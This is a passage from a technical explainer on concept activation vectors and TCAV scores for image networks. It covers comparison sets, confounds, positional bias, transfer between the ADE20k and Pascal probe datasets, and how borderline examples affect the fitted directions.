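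Nicolson and colleagues fitted "striped" CAVs for a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using a different random set each time, and mapped how much weight each vector put on each region of the image. Individual vectors favoured some regions over others, although stripes could be anywhere in the pictures, and the favoured regions changed with the random set. When the maps were averaged over many vectors, the weight was even across the image. Averaging removes chance effects of this kind, but not the effects of systematic differences between the concept examples and the random set.

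### When more comparison pictures don't help

Suppose a layer has one unit for "female" and one for "person". Photographs of women have the activations (1, 1), photographs of men (0, 1), and empty scenes (0, 0). An analyst who wants a direction for "female" collects photographs of women. If the analyst compares them with photographs of men, the difference of means is (1, 0), which is the "female" direction. Comparing them with empty scenes gives (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away from it. Real activations scatter around these values, and adding more empty scenes makes the second estimate more precise, but it still centers on (1, 1).

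The error can produce a false finding. For example, a network's score for "bus stop" might rise when people of either sex are in the picture, so that its gradient is (0, 1) everywhere. Its conceptual sensitivity to "female" is 0 when the comparison photographs show men, but 0.71 for every picture when they show empty scenes, which gives a TCAV score of 1. An analyst using empty scenes would report that the network associates bus stops with women, and would get the same result every time they refitted the direction with new random scenes.

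A random draw from a general photograph collection falls between these cases, since it contains some people and some empty scenes. If the analyst removes the photographs of women and a share $q$ of the rest shows men, the comparison mean is $(0, q)$ and the difference of means is $(1,\, 1-q)$. An SVM with a weak penalty gives a different direction, because it finds the widest strip between the two sets and the photographs of men lie closest to those of women.

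| Share of men in the comparison set | Difference of means | Angle from "female" | Angle for the SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (1, 1) | 45° | 45° |
| 10% | (1, 0.9) | 42° | 0° |
| 50% | (1, 0.5) | 27° | 0° |
| 100% | (1, 0) | 0° | 0° |

The difference of means depends on the whole mixture, while in this noiseless example the SVM needs only a single photograph of a man to find the right direction. So a classifier can partly make up for a badly mixed comparison set, as long as the set includes some close cases. Neither method can recover "female" from empty scenes alone. This is an advantage of classifiers over the difference of means, although they also tend to subtract distractors.

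"Random" also means different things in different papers. Wenkmann and Garreau draw uniformly from the network's training data, so their random set can include pictures that show the concept. If these are typical concept pictures, they shorten the difference of means without changing its direction, as mislabelled concept examples do, but a classifier would give a large weight to an unlabelled zebra among the random pictures. Schnoor and colleagues also allow pure noise as a comparison. A vector for "blue" would then presumably contain much of what separates any photograph from noise. They call the non-concept distribution "rather arbitrary", and show that, in the worst case, deliberately manipulating the CAV can push sensitivities, and with them TCAV scores, towards a wrong conclusion.

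### Comparing one concept with another

Instead of random pictures, an analyst can use examples of a contrasting concept, as Kim and colleagues already proposed. The result is a relative CAV, such as "striped rather than dotted". For the difference of means, its relation to ordinary CAVs is simple. With $C$ for striped pictures, $D$ for dotted ones and $N$ for random ones,

$$\bar a_C - \bar a_D = (\bar a_C - \bar a_N) - (\bar a_D - \bar a_N) .$$

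The random pictures drop out, as does everything that striped and dotted pictures share on average, such as being close-ups of a patterned surface. This is an improvement if the analyst wants to know about stripes rather than patterns in general.

A TCAV score from a relative CAV, however, only compares the two concepts. Swapping the two sets of examples reverses the vector, so the scores for "striped rather than dotted" and "dotted rather than striped" add up to 1 (unless some sensitivities are exactly zero). A high score for one is thus the same finding as a low score for the other. A high score for "striped rather than dotted" also does not show that stripes raise the class score. For example, if the sensitivity is −0.1 along the ordinary "striped" vector and −0.6 along the "dotted" one, before either is scaled to length one, the relative sensitivity is +0.5 because stripes lower the class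 score less than dots do.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) extends the contrast to a whole list of concepts. It finds visual attributes that distinguish the classes, such as "yellow beak", and cuts out the parts of each image that show them. For each attribute, it subtracts the average activation of cut-outs showing *other* attributes from the average for cut-outs showing this one. Using cut-outs keeps much of the background out of the vector. But each concept's definition now depends on the list of attributes, so two analysts with the same pictures of yellow beaks could get different vectors if their lists differ. If most of the other cut-outs show beaks of different colours, the subtraction cancels "beak" and the vector mainly represents yellow, whereas if they show wings and tails, "beak" stays in.

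### Entangled concepts in an artificial dataset

With ordinary photographs, nobody knows which concepts a network has had to learn, or how they are related. Nicolson and colleagues built an artificial dataset, Elements, to control both. Each picture contains four shapes that vary in colour, texture, size, brightness and position. The simple version has three colours, four shapes and three textures. The network has to recognise every combination of two or three of these properties, such as "red triangles" or "striped blue squares", which makes 69 classes. It can't do that accurately without representing colour, shape and texture. The concept examples for "red" are pictures in which all four shapes are red, and the comparison set is a random selection of pictures.

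Concept activation vectors (CAVs) for mutually exclusive properties, such as red and blue, often pointed in partly opposite directions, even when all combinations were equally likely. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network's representation of red also includes "not blue" and "not green", because the presence of one colour makes the others less likely.

The comparison set could produce the same pattern without any such reasoning in the network. Suppose each of $k$ equally common colours has its own unit, which is 1 for shapes of that colour and 0 otherwise. With three colours, red pictures have the mean (1, 0, 0) and random pictures have the mean (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the vector for red is the difference, (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The vector for blue has its 2/3 in a different position, and its cosine similarity with the red vector is −0.5. For $k$ colours the similarity is $-1/(k-1)$, which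 is −0.2 for the six colours in the standard version of Elements. Nicolson and colleagues did find weaker negative similarities there, which they attributed to the larger number of concepts in each group. Units that each respond to one colour would therefore give the reported trend even if the network had not learned that colours exclude each other. A comparison with uncoloured shapes could distinguish the explanations, although the network has never seen such shapes and its activations for them might be unusual.

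The same reasoning applies to the misleading "red" vector, which received a high TCAV score for striped triangles in the version of Elements where only triangles could be red. If the concept examples also obeyed that rule, as the description of the data suggests, the red pictures showed only triangles, while the random pictures also contained squares and circles. The two sets would then differ in shape as well as redness, whatever the network had learned. This version also had blue and green triangles, and using them as the comparison set would have removed the difference in shape.

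In a third version, Nicolson and colleagues made red and triangle occur only together. The CAVs for the two concepts became almost as similar to each other as CAVs trained repeatedly for a single concept. No comparison set taken from the data can separate the two concepts, because the data contain no triangle that isn't red. The analyst could create images of red squares, but training never required the network to distinguish the two properties, so it may have no separate direction for either.

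### Random or "absent": a test on skin lesions

The choice of comparison pictures also matters with real images. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested it with concepts that dermatologists use. In a separate collection of skin photographs, experts had labelled features such as vascular structures (visible blood vessels) as regular, irregular or absent. For each concept, the team took 70 pictures and fitted 30 CAVs, using either random skin pictures or pictures labelled "absent" as the comparison.

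On accuracy alone, the "absent" pictures look like a better comparison than random ones. With random pictures, the concept classifiers were only 50 to 65% accurate on held-back pictures, where guessing gives 50%. With "absent" pictures, they were 60 to 75% accurate. Accuracy was 80 to 90% for simple visual features that might mislead the network, such as a ruler or dark corners in the photograph.

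The concept activation vectors (CAVs) are evidence against using the "absent" comparison. Regular and irregular vascular structures are opposites, so their CAVs should point away from each other. With the "absent" comparison, however, the CAV for regular structures had a positive similarity (0.11) to the one for irregular structures, and zero or negative similarity to every other concept. With random pictures, this pattern disappeared. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the two concepts looked alike because they shared a comparison set.

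That could happen if, for example, one unit responded to the presence of vessels and another to their regularity. Regular vessels would then have the activations (1, 1), irregular ones (1, −1), and skin without vessels (0, 0). Comparing each concept with "absent" gives the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular rather than opposite because both include the presence of vessels. Comparing regular with irregular vessels gives (0, 2), which is regularity alone. In this example, the CAVs learned against "absent" pictures partly encode whether vessels are present, although their labels describe what the vessels are like.

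Sharing comparison pictures also makes concept vectors similar by chance. Suppose two concept sets of $n$ pictures each are random draws from one population, and the mean of the same $N$ comparison pictures is subtracted from each set's mean. The random error in the comparison mean enters both vectors, and in a layer with many units their cosine similarity is about $n/(n+N)$. With 70 pictures in each concept set and 70 in the shared comparison set, that is 0.5, even though neither set represents a concept. Nicolson and colleagues avoid this by leaving out pairs of vectors fitted with the same random set when they average similarities. But different random sets drawn from a limited supply of "absent" pictures can still overlap, so part of the 0.11 may be due to chance.

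The TCAV scores did not reveal the problems with the comparison sets. With either set, many scores were consistent from layer to layer, and the irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still decline to interpret the scores from either set, because one gives poor accuracy and the other gives directions that don't match their labels. Their significance test would not have settled whether the scores were meaningful. It compares a concept's TCAV scores with those of CAVs fitted to random pictures, so it can detect a vector that reflects only chance, but not one that consistently measures the wrong thing.

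### Choosing a comparison set

The analyst should write the question as a contrast before collecting any pictures. The comparison inputs should then lack the concept but match the concept examples in everything the question doesn't mention.

| Question | Comparison set | What the vector contains |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score depend on whether a person is female? | Men in similar settings | "Female" |
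| Does the score depend on whether a woman is in the picture? | Similar settings without people | "Female" and "person" |
| Does the score depend on stripes rather than on other patterns? | Dotted and zigzagged surfaces | "Striped", without "patterned" |
| Which photographs in a collection show stripes? | Random photographs from that collection | Whatever sets striped pictures apart there |

Random pictures are the right comparison for the last question, because a detector will have to deal with the same mixture in use. They are a weaker choice for the other questions, even though they are the easiest to get. High accuracy is a poor reason to choose one comparison set over another. Women are easier to tell from empty scenes than from men, so the less suitable comparison will often give the more accurate classifier.

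Matched pictures are scarcer, so the comparison mean varies more by chance. In the example with women and men, suppose the "person" unit has variance 1 among photographs of men. With 50 such photographs, the comparison mean has a standard deviation of 0.14 in that unit. The error would be 1 even with unlimited empty scenes, so the small matched set is clearly better. In a layer with thousands of units, the random errors add up, and a large random set may be preferable if the mismatch is slight.

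To check whether two comparison sets define different concepts, an analyst can fit the CAV many times with each set, keeping the concept examples the same, and compare the similarities within and between the two groups of vectors. If the vectors have length one and the draws are independent, the average similarity between groups divided by the geometric mean of the two average similarities within groups estimates how similar the vectors would be without chance variation. If the similarity is 0.95 within each group but only 0.60 between groups, the estimate is 0.63, and the two sets define different concepts. If it is 0.50 within each group and 0.45 between groups, the estimate is 0.90, so the low similarity is mostly due to chance, and larger draws should make the vectors more similar.

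## Which examples stand for the concept

After settling on a comparison set, an analyst still has to decide how many concept examples to collect and where to find them. Collecting more examples mainly makes the CAV vary less from one draw to the next. The source affects what the CAV represents, because striped pictures from one source usually share other features too, and those features remain however many pictures the analyst collects from it.

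### How many examples

In the covariance formula for the difference of means, each set's variance is divided by its size. If both sets are equally spread, the concept examples therefore account for

$$\frac{1/n}{1/n + 1/N} = \frac{N}{n+N}$$

of the total. With 30 concept examples and 300 random pictures, that is 300/330, or 91%. Even an unlimited supply of random pictures could remove only the other 9%, whereas 30 more concept examples would remove 45%.

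If a concept example costs $c$ times as much as a random picture, the variance for a given budget is lowest when the number of random pictures is $N = n\sqrt{c}$, where $n$ is the number of concept examples. Using 30 concept examples and 300 random pictures is therefore best if a concept example costs a hundred times as much, which is plausible when a specialist has to label it. For stripes, which anyone can find in seconds, the analyst should collect more concept examples.

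The usual error bars leave out most of this variance. The standard refits, such as those of Nicolson and colleagues, redraw only the random pictures. With 30 concept pictures and 300 random ones, the standard deviation across these refits is about 30% of the full standard deviation. A concept can therefore pass a significance test based on these refits and still get a different score with 30 other concept pictures. To include the missing variance, the analyst can also redraw the concept examples, sampling $n$ of them with replacement for each refit.

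Wenkmann and Garreau directly tested the effect of the number of concept examples. They kept the procedure for the random inputs fixed, drew concept sets of different sizes from one pool, and refitted the CAV each time. In all four of their settings, larger concept sets generally gave steadier vectors and conceptual sensitivities. The TCAV scores, which depend only on the signs of those sensitivities, improved less regularly.

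Part of this improvement may come from the limited size of the pool. If a concept has 50 pictures and none repeats within a draw, any two draws of 40 share at least 30 pictures. The variance of their means is then only about a fifth of what it would be if each draw used 40 new pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau also warn that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

### What the examples share

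Suppose the concept shifts the activations by a vector $c$, and some other feature shifts them by $r$. A share $p_C$ of the concept examples has the other feature, and so does a share $p_N$ of the comparison set. If the two effects simply add up, the difference of means settles at

$$v = c + (p_C - p_N)\, r .$$

This formula does not include the number of examples, so adding more examples does not remove a confound from the vector. A confound is a feature that accompanies the concept in the examples without being part of it.

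Hedges are a real case. Nicolson and colleagues compared CAVs for everyday concepts in a network trained on ImageNet, and the ones most similar to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". They noticed that many of the hedge examples showed a hedge beside a path or road. If, say, 80% of the hedge pictures and 20% of the comparison pictures contained a road, the vector would be $c + 0.6\,r$. With $c$ and $r$ perpendicular and equally long, its cosine similarity to the "road" direction would be 0.51. (Hedges also border streets in the photographs that the network learned from, so the network itself may link the two. The similarity alone doesn't show how much of it came from the examples.)

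A classifier can sometimes separate the two features if it has enough exceptions to learn from, such as hedges in a field. *Probing the Probes* (2025) provides some evidence of this. It shows synthetic images that strongly activate CAVs fitted to between 10 and 1,000 training pictures. With few pictures, the images for the classifier and for the difference of means showed similar features. With more pictures, the classifier's images for "dog" emphasised eyes and snouts, and those for "car" contained fewer spurious features. The images for the difference of means hardly changed, as expected from its formula. This evidence comes from inspecting generated images for two concepts, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it.

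Analysts can easily overlook position as a feature that the examples share. Many layers of an image network keep a grid of cells, so the CAV has a separate group of entries for each region of the picture. Nicolson and colleagues mapped the length of each group, called its spatial norm, for their "striped" CAVs. For example, if a layer has two cells with two units each, the CAV (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) has a spatial norm of 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The gradient in the right-hand cell then has no effect on the conceptual sensitivity.

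The researchers then controlled where the concept appeared. In some sets of artificial Elements pictures, they put all the shapes with the concept on the left, and in others, on the right. In photographs, they greyed out either the middle or the edges. The CAVs had large norms roughly where the concept had been and norms near zero elsewhere.

Position also changed the TCAV scores. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes that depend on location, such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the CAVs for "striped" and "striped left" both had high scores, but the scores for "striped right" often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. An analyst whose striped examples were all on the right could therefore conclude that the class does not depend on stripes.

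This network had to learn about position, so the effect is probably weaker in ordinary networks. Still, Nicolson and colleagues also give examples from the ImageNet network, including the class "anemone fish", in which the "edges" and "middle" versions of at least one concept scored on opposite sides of the chance level. They picked these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often this happens. Early results for a vision transformer trained on the location-dependent classes also varied with position, though much less than those for a ResNet-50.

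The skin lesion pictures contained an unintended positional bias. The CAV for "dark borders", which are blacked-out strips in the photograph, had its largest norms only at the top of the picture. Nicolson and colleagues suspected that the examples were the cause, so they flipped the pictures at random, horizontally and vertically, and refitted the CAV. Its accuracy improved, but the norms stayed almost as lopsided. The examples were part of the problem, but the remaining asymmetry seems to come from the network.

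Misleading examples can also be deliberate: Davis Brown and Henry Kvinge showed that someone who manipulates the concept examples can change what TCAV reports.

### One concept from two collections

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, examined what happens when the examples come from a different source. They studied one network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The concept examples and comparison inputs came from two labelled probe datasets in Broden, ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103 pictures). On each dataset, they fitted one CAV for each of 32 concepts that occur in more than 1% of the pictures.

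They measured how well each CAV detects its concept using the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a picture with the concept scores higher than one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. They compared the two CAVs for each concept using cosine similarity.

| Concept | AUC, ADE20k | AUC, Pascal | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
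| Ceiling | 96.6% | 93.0% | 0.267 |
| Pole | 89.0% | 79.3% | 0.059 |
| Rock | 92.6% | 82.8% | −0.024 |
| Mean of all 32 | 92.0% | 88.1% | 0.087 |

The two "rock" vectors both detect rocks well, yet they are nearly perpendicular. Ramaswamy and colleagues report a mean similarity close to zero, but give it as 0.087 in their figure and 0.078 in their text. One is probably a misprint with the digits swapped.

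Other explanation methods also gave different results for the two collections. One predicts the network's output from the labelled concepts in a picture. Its explanation of the class "hockey arena" used grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Another method, NetDissect, labels single units with the concept they respond to. Of 123 units, 60 received very different labels with the two collections. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

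Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that such explanations apply only to pictures from the same distribution as the probe dataset. For CAVs, low similarity is not enough to show this, because it can have several causes.

### Why the two vectors might differ

Confounds could produce exactly this pattern. Suppose a layer has three units with independent noise of variance 1, and the concept raises unit 1 by 1. In the first collection, the concept comes with a feature that raises unit 2 by 3. In the second, it comes with a different feature that raises unit 3 by 3. The mean differences are (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), each of length $\sqrt{10}$, so their cosine similarity is

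$$\frac{1 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 3}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.1 .$$

If the noise is normal, the AUC is $\Phi(g/\sqrt{2})$, where $g$ is the gap between the two group means along the unit-length CAV and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each CAV has a gap of $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16, and an AUC of 98.7% on the collection used to fit it. On the other collection, the gap is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, and the AUC is 58.8%. The pure concept direction, (1, 0, 0), has an AUC of 76.0% on both. An analyst who tests only on the collection used for fitting would therefore prefer the confounded vector.

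Estimation noise could also make the two CAVs dissimilar, even without any confound. In a layer with $d$ units of variance 1, let the concept move the mean activation by a distance $D$, and let the comparison set be unlimited. The noise in the mean of $n$ concept examples adds a random vector with a squared length of about $d/n$. Two CAVs from separate draws then have a cosine similarity of about

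$$\frac{D^2}{D^2 + d/n} .$$

With 17,000 units, a distance of 7 and 30 concept examples, this is 0.08, while each CAV still has an AUC of about 92%. Both values are close to the averages for ADE20k and Pascal, although both draws in this calculation come from the same source.

A third possibility is redundant coding, in which several parts of the layer carry the same information. Suppose the concept raises two units by 3 each. One classifier uses only the first unit and another uses only the second, which can happen with a lasso penalty. Their vectors are perpendicular, but each has an AUC of 98.3% on either collection. Refitting with the difference of means would give two vectors with similar directions, because that method would use both units in both collections.

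To tell these explanations apart, the analyst should test each CAV on both the concept pictures and the comparison pictures from the other collection.

| Explanation | Similarity of refits within one collection | AUC on the other collection |
|---|---|---|
| Different confounds | High, with enough examples | Much lower than at home |
| Estimation noise | Low | About the same as at home |
| Redundant coding | High or low | About the same as at home |

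A CAV may also have a lower AUC on another collection because the concept is harder to detect there, for example because the dogs are smaller. Its AUC should therefore be compared with that of a CAV fitted to that collection. A CAV with 59% has failed to transfer if the local one has 99%, but 79% would be a success if the local one had 80%. The AUCs that Ramaswamy and colleagues give for ADE20k and Pascal measure how learnable a concept is within each collection, so we can't tell from them whether a low AUC reflects poor transfer or a harder collection.

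Other evidence suggests that confounds partly explain the differences between collections. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), a preprint, notes that bedroom pictures in Pascal tend to show an animal or a person on the bed, while those in ADE20k do not. A "bed" vector from Pascal could therefore partly represent pets. The NetDissect result also suggests confounds. A unit is a fixed direction that the analyst doesn't have to fit, so estimation noise in a CAV can't explain why a unit's label changes from "pool table" to "horse". The unit could respond to both, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a unit's score for the other collection's label was usually below the threshold for a meaningful response.

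The team itself suspects the cause is that the collections contain the concepts at different rates. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. A different rate does not by itself change the direction of a difference-of-means vector, but it does affect the noise. After the team set aside 40% of each collection for tuning and testing, about 730 dog pictures remained in Pascal and only about 60 in ADE20k. Noise is therefore a serious possible explanation for dogs in ADE20k, but less so for chairs, which appear in over 13% of both collections.

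In another of the preprint's experiments, which used no concept labels, the team removed the network's final linear layer and trained a new one on each probe dataset to reproduce the original scene predictions. The new layer matched those predictions for only 63.7% of the Pascal pictures and 75.7% of the ADE20k pictures. The original layer would match them all, so suitable directions existed, but training on the probe datasets did not recover them. The team attributes this to the difference between the probe datasets and the scene photographs used to train the network. Having too few pictures could also contribute, since Pascal has on average only 28 for each of the 365 scene classes and ADE20k has 54.

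The comparison of ADE20k with Pascal changes both the concept examples and the comparison pictures. As Nicolson and colleagues point out, Ramaswamy and colleagues did not vary the comparison pictures separately, so the low similarity can't be attributed entirely to the concept examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested TCAV on only one network.

### Concepts that are hard to learn

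A confound distorts a concept direction most when the concept has a weak effect on the activations. In the three-unit example, the concept raised its unit by 1 and each confound raised its own by 3, which gave the two vectors a similarity of 0.1. If the concept raised its unit by 3 and each confound raised its own by 1, the similarity would be 0.9.

Many commonly used concepts do seem to be weak in this sense. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted linear classifiers for the Broden concepts to the features of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They scored each classifier by normalised average precision, which is high if the classifier ranks pictures with the concept above the rest, and which corrects for how common the concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts, against 37.5% for the scene classes that people use them to explain. In a collection of bird photographs, the medians were 2.3%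 for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

For example, the class "bathroom" scored 43.3%. Its five most important concepts, according to one explanation method, were toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). In all ten scene classes that Ramaswamy and colleagues sampled, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to learn than the class itself. They argue that such explanations are doubtful, because a network is unlikely to recognise a bathroom by first recognising a screen door if screen doors are harder to recognise than bathrooms.

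The argument has a gap because the class scores come from a network trained to recognise those classes, while the concept scores come from a linear classifier on top of features learned for another task. (Features from the scene network gave similar results.) A concept may therefore score badly because it has few labelled examples, or because the network represents it in a way that a linear classifier can't detect. A network may also combine many weak cues into one reliable judgement. Whatever the cause, if a concept classifier barely works on held-back pictures, small accidental differences between the two sets of examples can dominate the direction an analyst gets from it.

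### Choosing the examples

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This makes sense for describing how the network behaves on such data, but it can also preserve a confound. If hedges border roads in the training photographs, a similar probe dataset will have the same bias, and the "hedge" vector will still contain "road". If the direction is meant to represent the concept alone, the examples should vary in as many other respects as possible.

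Using several sources helps if their confounds differ. Suppose each source adds its own confound of size 3, as in the three-unit example, and the analyst averages the mean differences from $k$ sources. Each confound then has size $3/k$ in the average, and the average's similarity to the pure concept direction is $1/\sqrt{1 + 9/k}$.

| Number of sources | Similarity to the concept | AUC on a new source |
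|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 61.8% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 63.8% |
| 9 | 0.71 | 69.1% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 76.0% |

Progress is slow because the confounds in this example are strong. With weaker confounds, two or three sources may be enough. If all the sources have the same confound, adding sources doesn't help.

The analyst should calculate the difference within each source before averaging across sources. Merging the collections first would add a new confound. About 92% of the dog pictures in Pascal and ADE20k come from Pascal, but only 31% of the pictures without dogs do. A "dog" vector from the merged collection would therefore contain about 61% of the average difference between Pascal and ADE20k pictures, including any difference in framing or image quality.

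Varied backgrounds reduce confounds within a source. For "striped", the analyst can include clothes, animals, walls and flags, photographed indoors and outdoors, with the stripes in different parts of the picture. Flipping or shifting pictures easily varies the position. If a confound can't be avoided, as with roads beside hedges, it should appear equally often in the comparison set, so that $p_C - p_N$ is zero.

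Matched pairs go further. Each pair shows the same scene with and without the concept, and the CAV is the average difference within the pairs. Everything that stays the same in a pair cancels out, including confounds that the analyst hasn't thought of. Pairs also reduce noise. If a unit has variance $\sigma^2$ and its activations in the two pictures of a pair have correlation $\rho$, the variance of its entry in the CAV is

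$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n} .$$

With 30 pairs and a correlation of 0.9, this variance is $0.0067\,\sigma^2$. Without pairs, the analyst would need 150 concept examples to get the same variance, even with unlimited comparison pictures.

Pairs are easy to make for a timestamp, but harder for a bed or a hedge. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using generative models to produce images with and without a concept, to see how the network's predictions change. An analyst could also use these images to fit a CAV. However, the editing can become a confound if every picture with the concept has been edited. The analyst can avoid this by adding the concept to half of the original pictures and removing it from the other half, as long as both kinds of editing leave similar traces.

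Whatever the examples, the analyst should keep one source out of the fitting and report the AUC there as well as at home.

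## Borderline examples and how to judge their influence

Every fitting method needs a label for each picture, but informed people disagree or can't decide how to label some pictures. A plaid shirt has bands running in two directions, and corrugated iron has ridges that look like stripes in some light. An analyst who collects examples of "striped" has to put such pictures in the concept set or the comparison set, or leave them out, and this choice can change the CAV's direction.

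### Categories without sharp edges

Psychologists have studied doubtful category members since the 1970s. Eleanor Rosch argued that everyday categories form around clusters of attributes that tend to occur together. For example, an animal with feathers usually has wings and can fly. The prototype of "bird" has all the attributes in the cluster, and people judge whether something is a bird by how similar it is to the prototype. Rosch also introduced typicality, which is how well a member represents its category.

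An example can be atypical of a category and still clearly belong to it. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, gives the example of grandmothers. White hair and a rocking chair make a woman a more typical grandmother, but whether she is one depends only on whether her child is a parent. Similarly, a penguin is an atypical bird but clearly belongs among the concept examples. Without penguins and ostriches, a "bird" vector will be confounded with flying. Leaving them out makes the classifier look better because, according to Rosch and Mervis, the most typical members of a category have the least in common with other categories.

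McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) measured doubt about category membership in *Natural categories*. Thirty students judged whether the first item in each of 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", belonged to the second, and repeated the task in a later session. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was, on a scale up to 10. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often contradicted their own earlier answers.

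In one category, only 2 to 3% of answers about whether an item belonged went against the majority when the item's typicality was above 9. For items with a typicality between 6.4 and 8.3, 13 to 47% of answers did. One of these items had a typicality of 8.04, yet a slight majority said it did not belong. Doubtful members are common in other lists too. The textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories* describes a study in which people barely accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and barely rejected sponges, with no obvious gap between members and non-members.

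In Hampton's model, a person deciding whether an item belongs to a category estimates how similar it is to the prototype and says "yes" if the similarity exceeds a threshold. When he reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data, he found that most answers followed a threshold curve, on which the chance of a "yes" rises with typicality. Some items departed from the curve, for instance because they looked like members of the category but had a different underlying nature.

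A linear concept classifier computes $w \cdot a$ and compares the result with a threshold, $-b$. Two people can similarly disagree about a picture because one is stricter, which is a difference in threshold, or because they look for different things, which is a difference in direction. The CAV keeps only the direction, so differences in strictness should not affect it. In practice, a doubtful label can change both the classifier's direction and its threshold.

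### How hard one example pulls

When the concept direction is computed as a difference of means, one doubtful picture among many has little influence on it. Adding a picture with activations $a$ to $n$ concept examples moves their mean $\bar a_C$ by $(a - \bar a_C)/(n+1)$, wherever the picture lies relative to the boundary.

In logistic regression, a picture's weight depends on its margin, $m = t\,(w \cdot a + b)$, with the label $t$ again +1 or −1. The margin is positive if the picture is on the correct side of the boundary, and the weight is

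$$|r| = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}} .$$

This is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.018 at a margin of 4 and 0.982 at a margin of −4.

A hard-margin SVM, which allows no errors, gives weight only to pictures on the edge of the gap between the two sets. One of these pictures may determine the CAV, while a picture farther from the gap could move a long way without changing it.

To compare the three methods, take a layer with two units. The clear concept examples are at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the clear comparison pictures are at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). All three methods give the direction (1, 0), with a boundary halfway between the two sets. Now add a doubtful picture at (0, 2), on that boundary, and label it as a concept example.

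The closest points of the two sets are now (0, 2) and (−2, 1), so the SVM's vector points along the line between them, (2, 1), which is 26.6 degrees from the old direction. The mean of the concept examples moves from (2, 0) to (1.33, 0.67), so the difference of means turns 11.3 degrees, to (3.33, 0.67). The table also shows the results for 30 clear pictures on each side, 15 at each of the two positions.

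| Method | Turn with 2 clear pictures per side | Turn with 30 clear pictures per side |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 11.3° | 0.9° |
| Logistic regression (λ = 1) | 17° | 8° |
| Hard-margin SVM | 26.6° | 26.6° |

Adding more clear pictures nearly eliminates the turn in the difference of means, but it doesn't reduce the turn in the SVM, because none of the added pictures falls inside the new strip between (0, 2) and (−2, 1). The effect on logistic regression is between these two. With 30 clear pictures on each side, the doubtful one still has 44% of the total weight on the concept side, compared with 3% in the difference of means.

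Labelling the doubtful picture as a comparison picture turns each vector by the same angle in the opposite direction. How one person labels one doubtful picture can therefore move the SVM's vector by 53 degrees.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for layers with far more units than pictures, because most pictures there lie on the edge of the strip and share the weight. The difference of means is less safe than it looks in the table if the examples include many doubtful pictures of the same kind. Adding ten pictures at (0, 2) to 30 clear concept examples would turn its direction by 8 degrees.

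### When only the threshold moves

Suppose the doubtful picture is at (0, 0) instead of (0, 2). Labeling it as a concept example moves the SVM's boundary on the first unit from 0 to −1, and labeling it as a comparison picture moves the boundary to +1. The label therefore changes how the concept classifier sorts every picture between −1 and 1 on that unit. The CAV is (1, 0) either way, so all the conceptual sensitivities and the TCAV score stay the same.

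The difference is that (0, 0) lies on the line between the two group means, while (0, 2) lies off to one side. For the difference of means, let $D$ be the distance between the group means. If the new concept example falls short of the concept mean by $s$ along that line and lies a distance $u$ away from it, the vector turns by an angle $\theta$, with

$$\tan\theta = \frac{u}{(n+1)D - s} .$$

For the picture at (0, 2), with $n = 2$, this is 2/(3 × 4 − 2) = 0.2, which gives an angle of 11.3 degrees. For the picture at (0, 0), $u$ is zero and the vector doesn't turn. A picture with faint stripes that is otherwise like the rest should be close to the second case. A picture of a plaid shirt is more likely to lie off to one side, because it has something that the clear examples lack.

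### A procedure for judging the influence

An analyst can find out how much the doubtful pictures matter by refitting the CAV in four steps.

1. Mark the doubtful pictures before fitting anything. Several people label all the pictures independently, ideally twice, and a picture is doubtful if their answers differ. If the analyst waits for the classifier's output, "doubtful" will mean whatever the classifier finds hard, and it becomes tempting to remove pictures that spoil the result.
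2. Fit the CAV four times with the same clear pictures. The doubtful ones are concept examples in the first fit and comparison pictures in the second. The third fit leaves them out, and the fourth gives them soft labels between 0 and 1. If they fall into groups, such as plaid and corrugated iron, the analyst should also relabel one group at a time, since two groups may turn the vector in opposite directions and cancel out.
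3. Measure how far each vector turns from the one fitted without doubtful pictures, and compare this with the turn from resampling clear examples. With six doubtful pictures, a fair comparison is to swap six clear examples for six others.
4. Repeat the analysis that the CAV is for, such as the TCAV score, with each vector.

The third step is necessary because an angle is hard to interpret by itself. In a layer with thousands of units, resampling alone can turn the vector a lot, so a ten-degree turn from relabelling may not be unusual. But relabelling tends to turn the vector in the same direction each time, whereas the direction varies with resampling. If the two effects are hard to tell apart, the analyst can therefore average many resampled vectors for each labelling and compare the averages.

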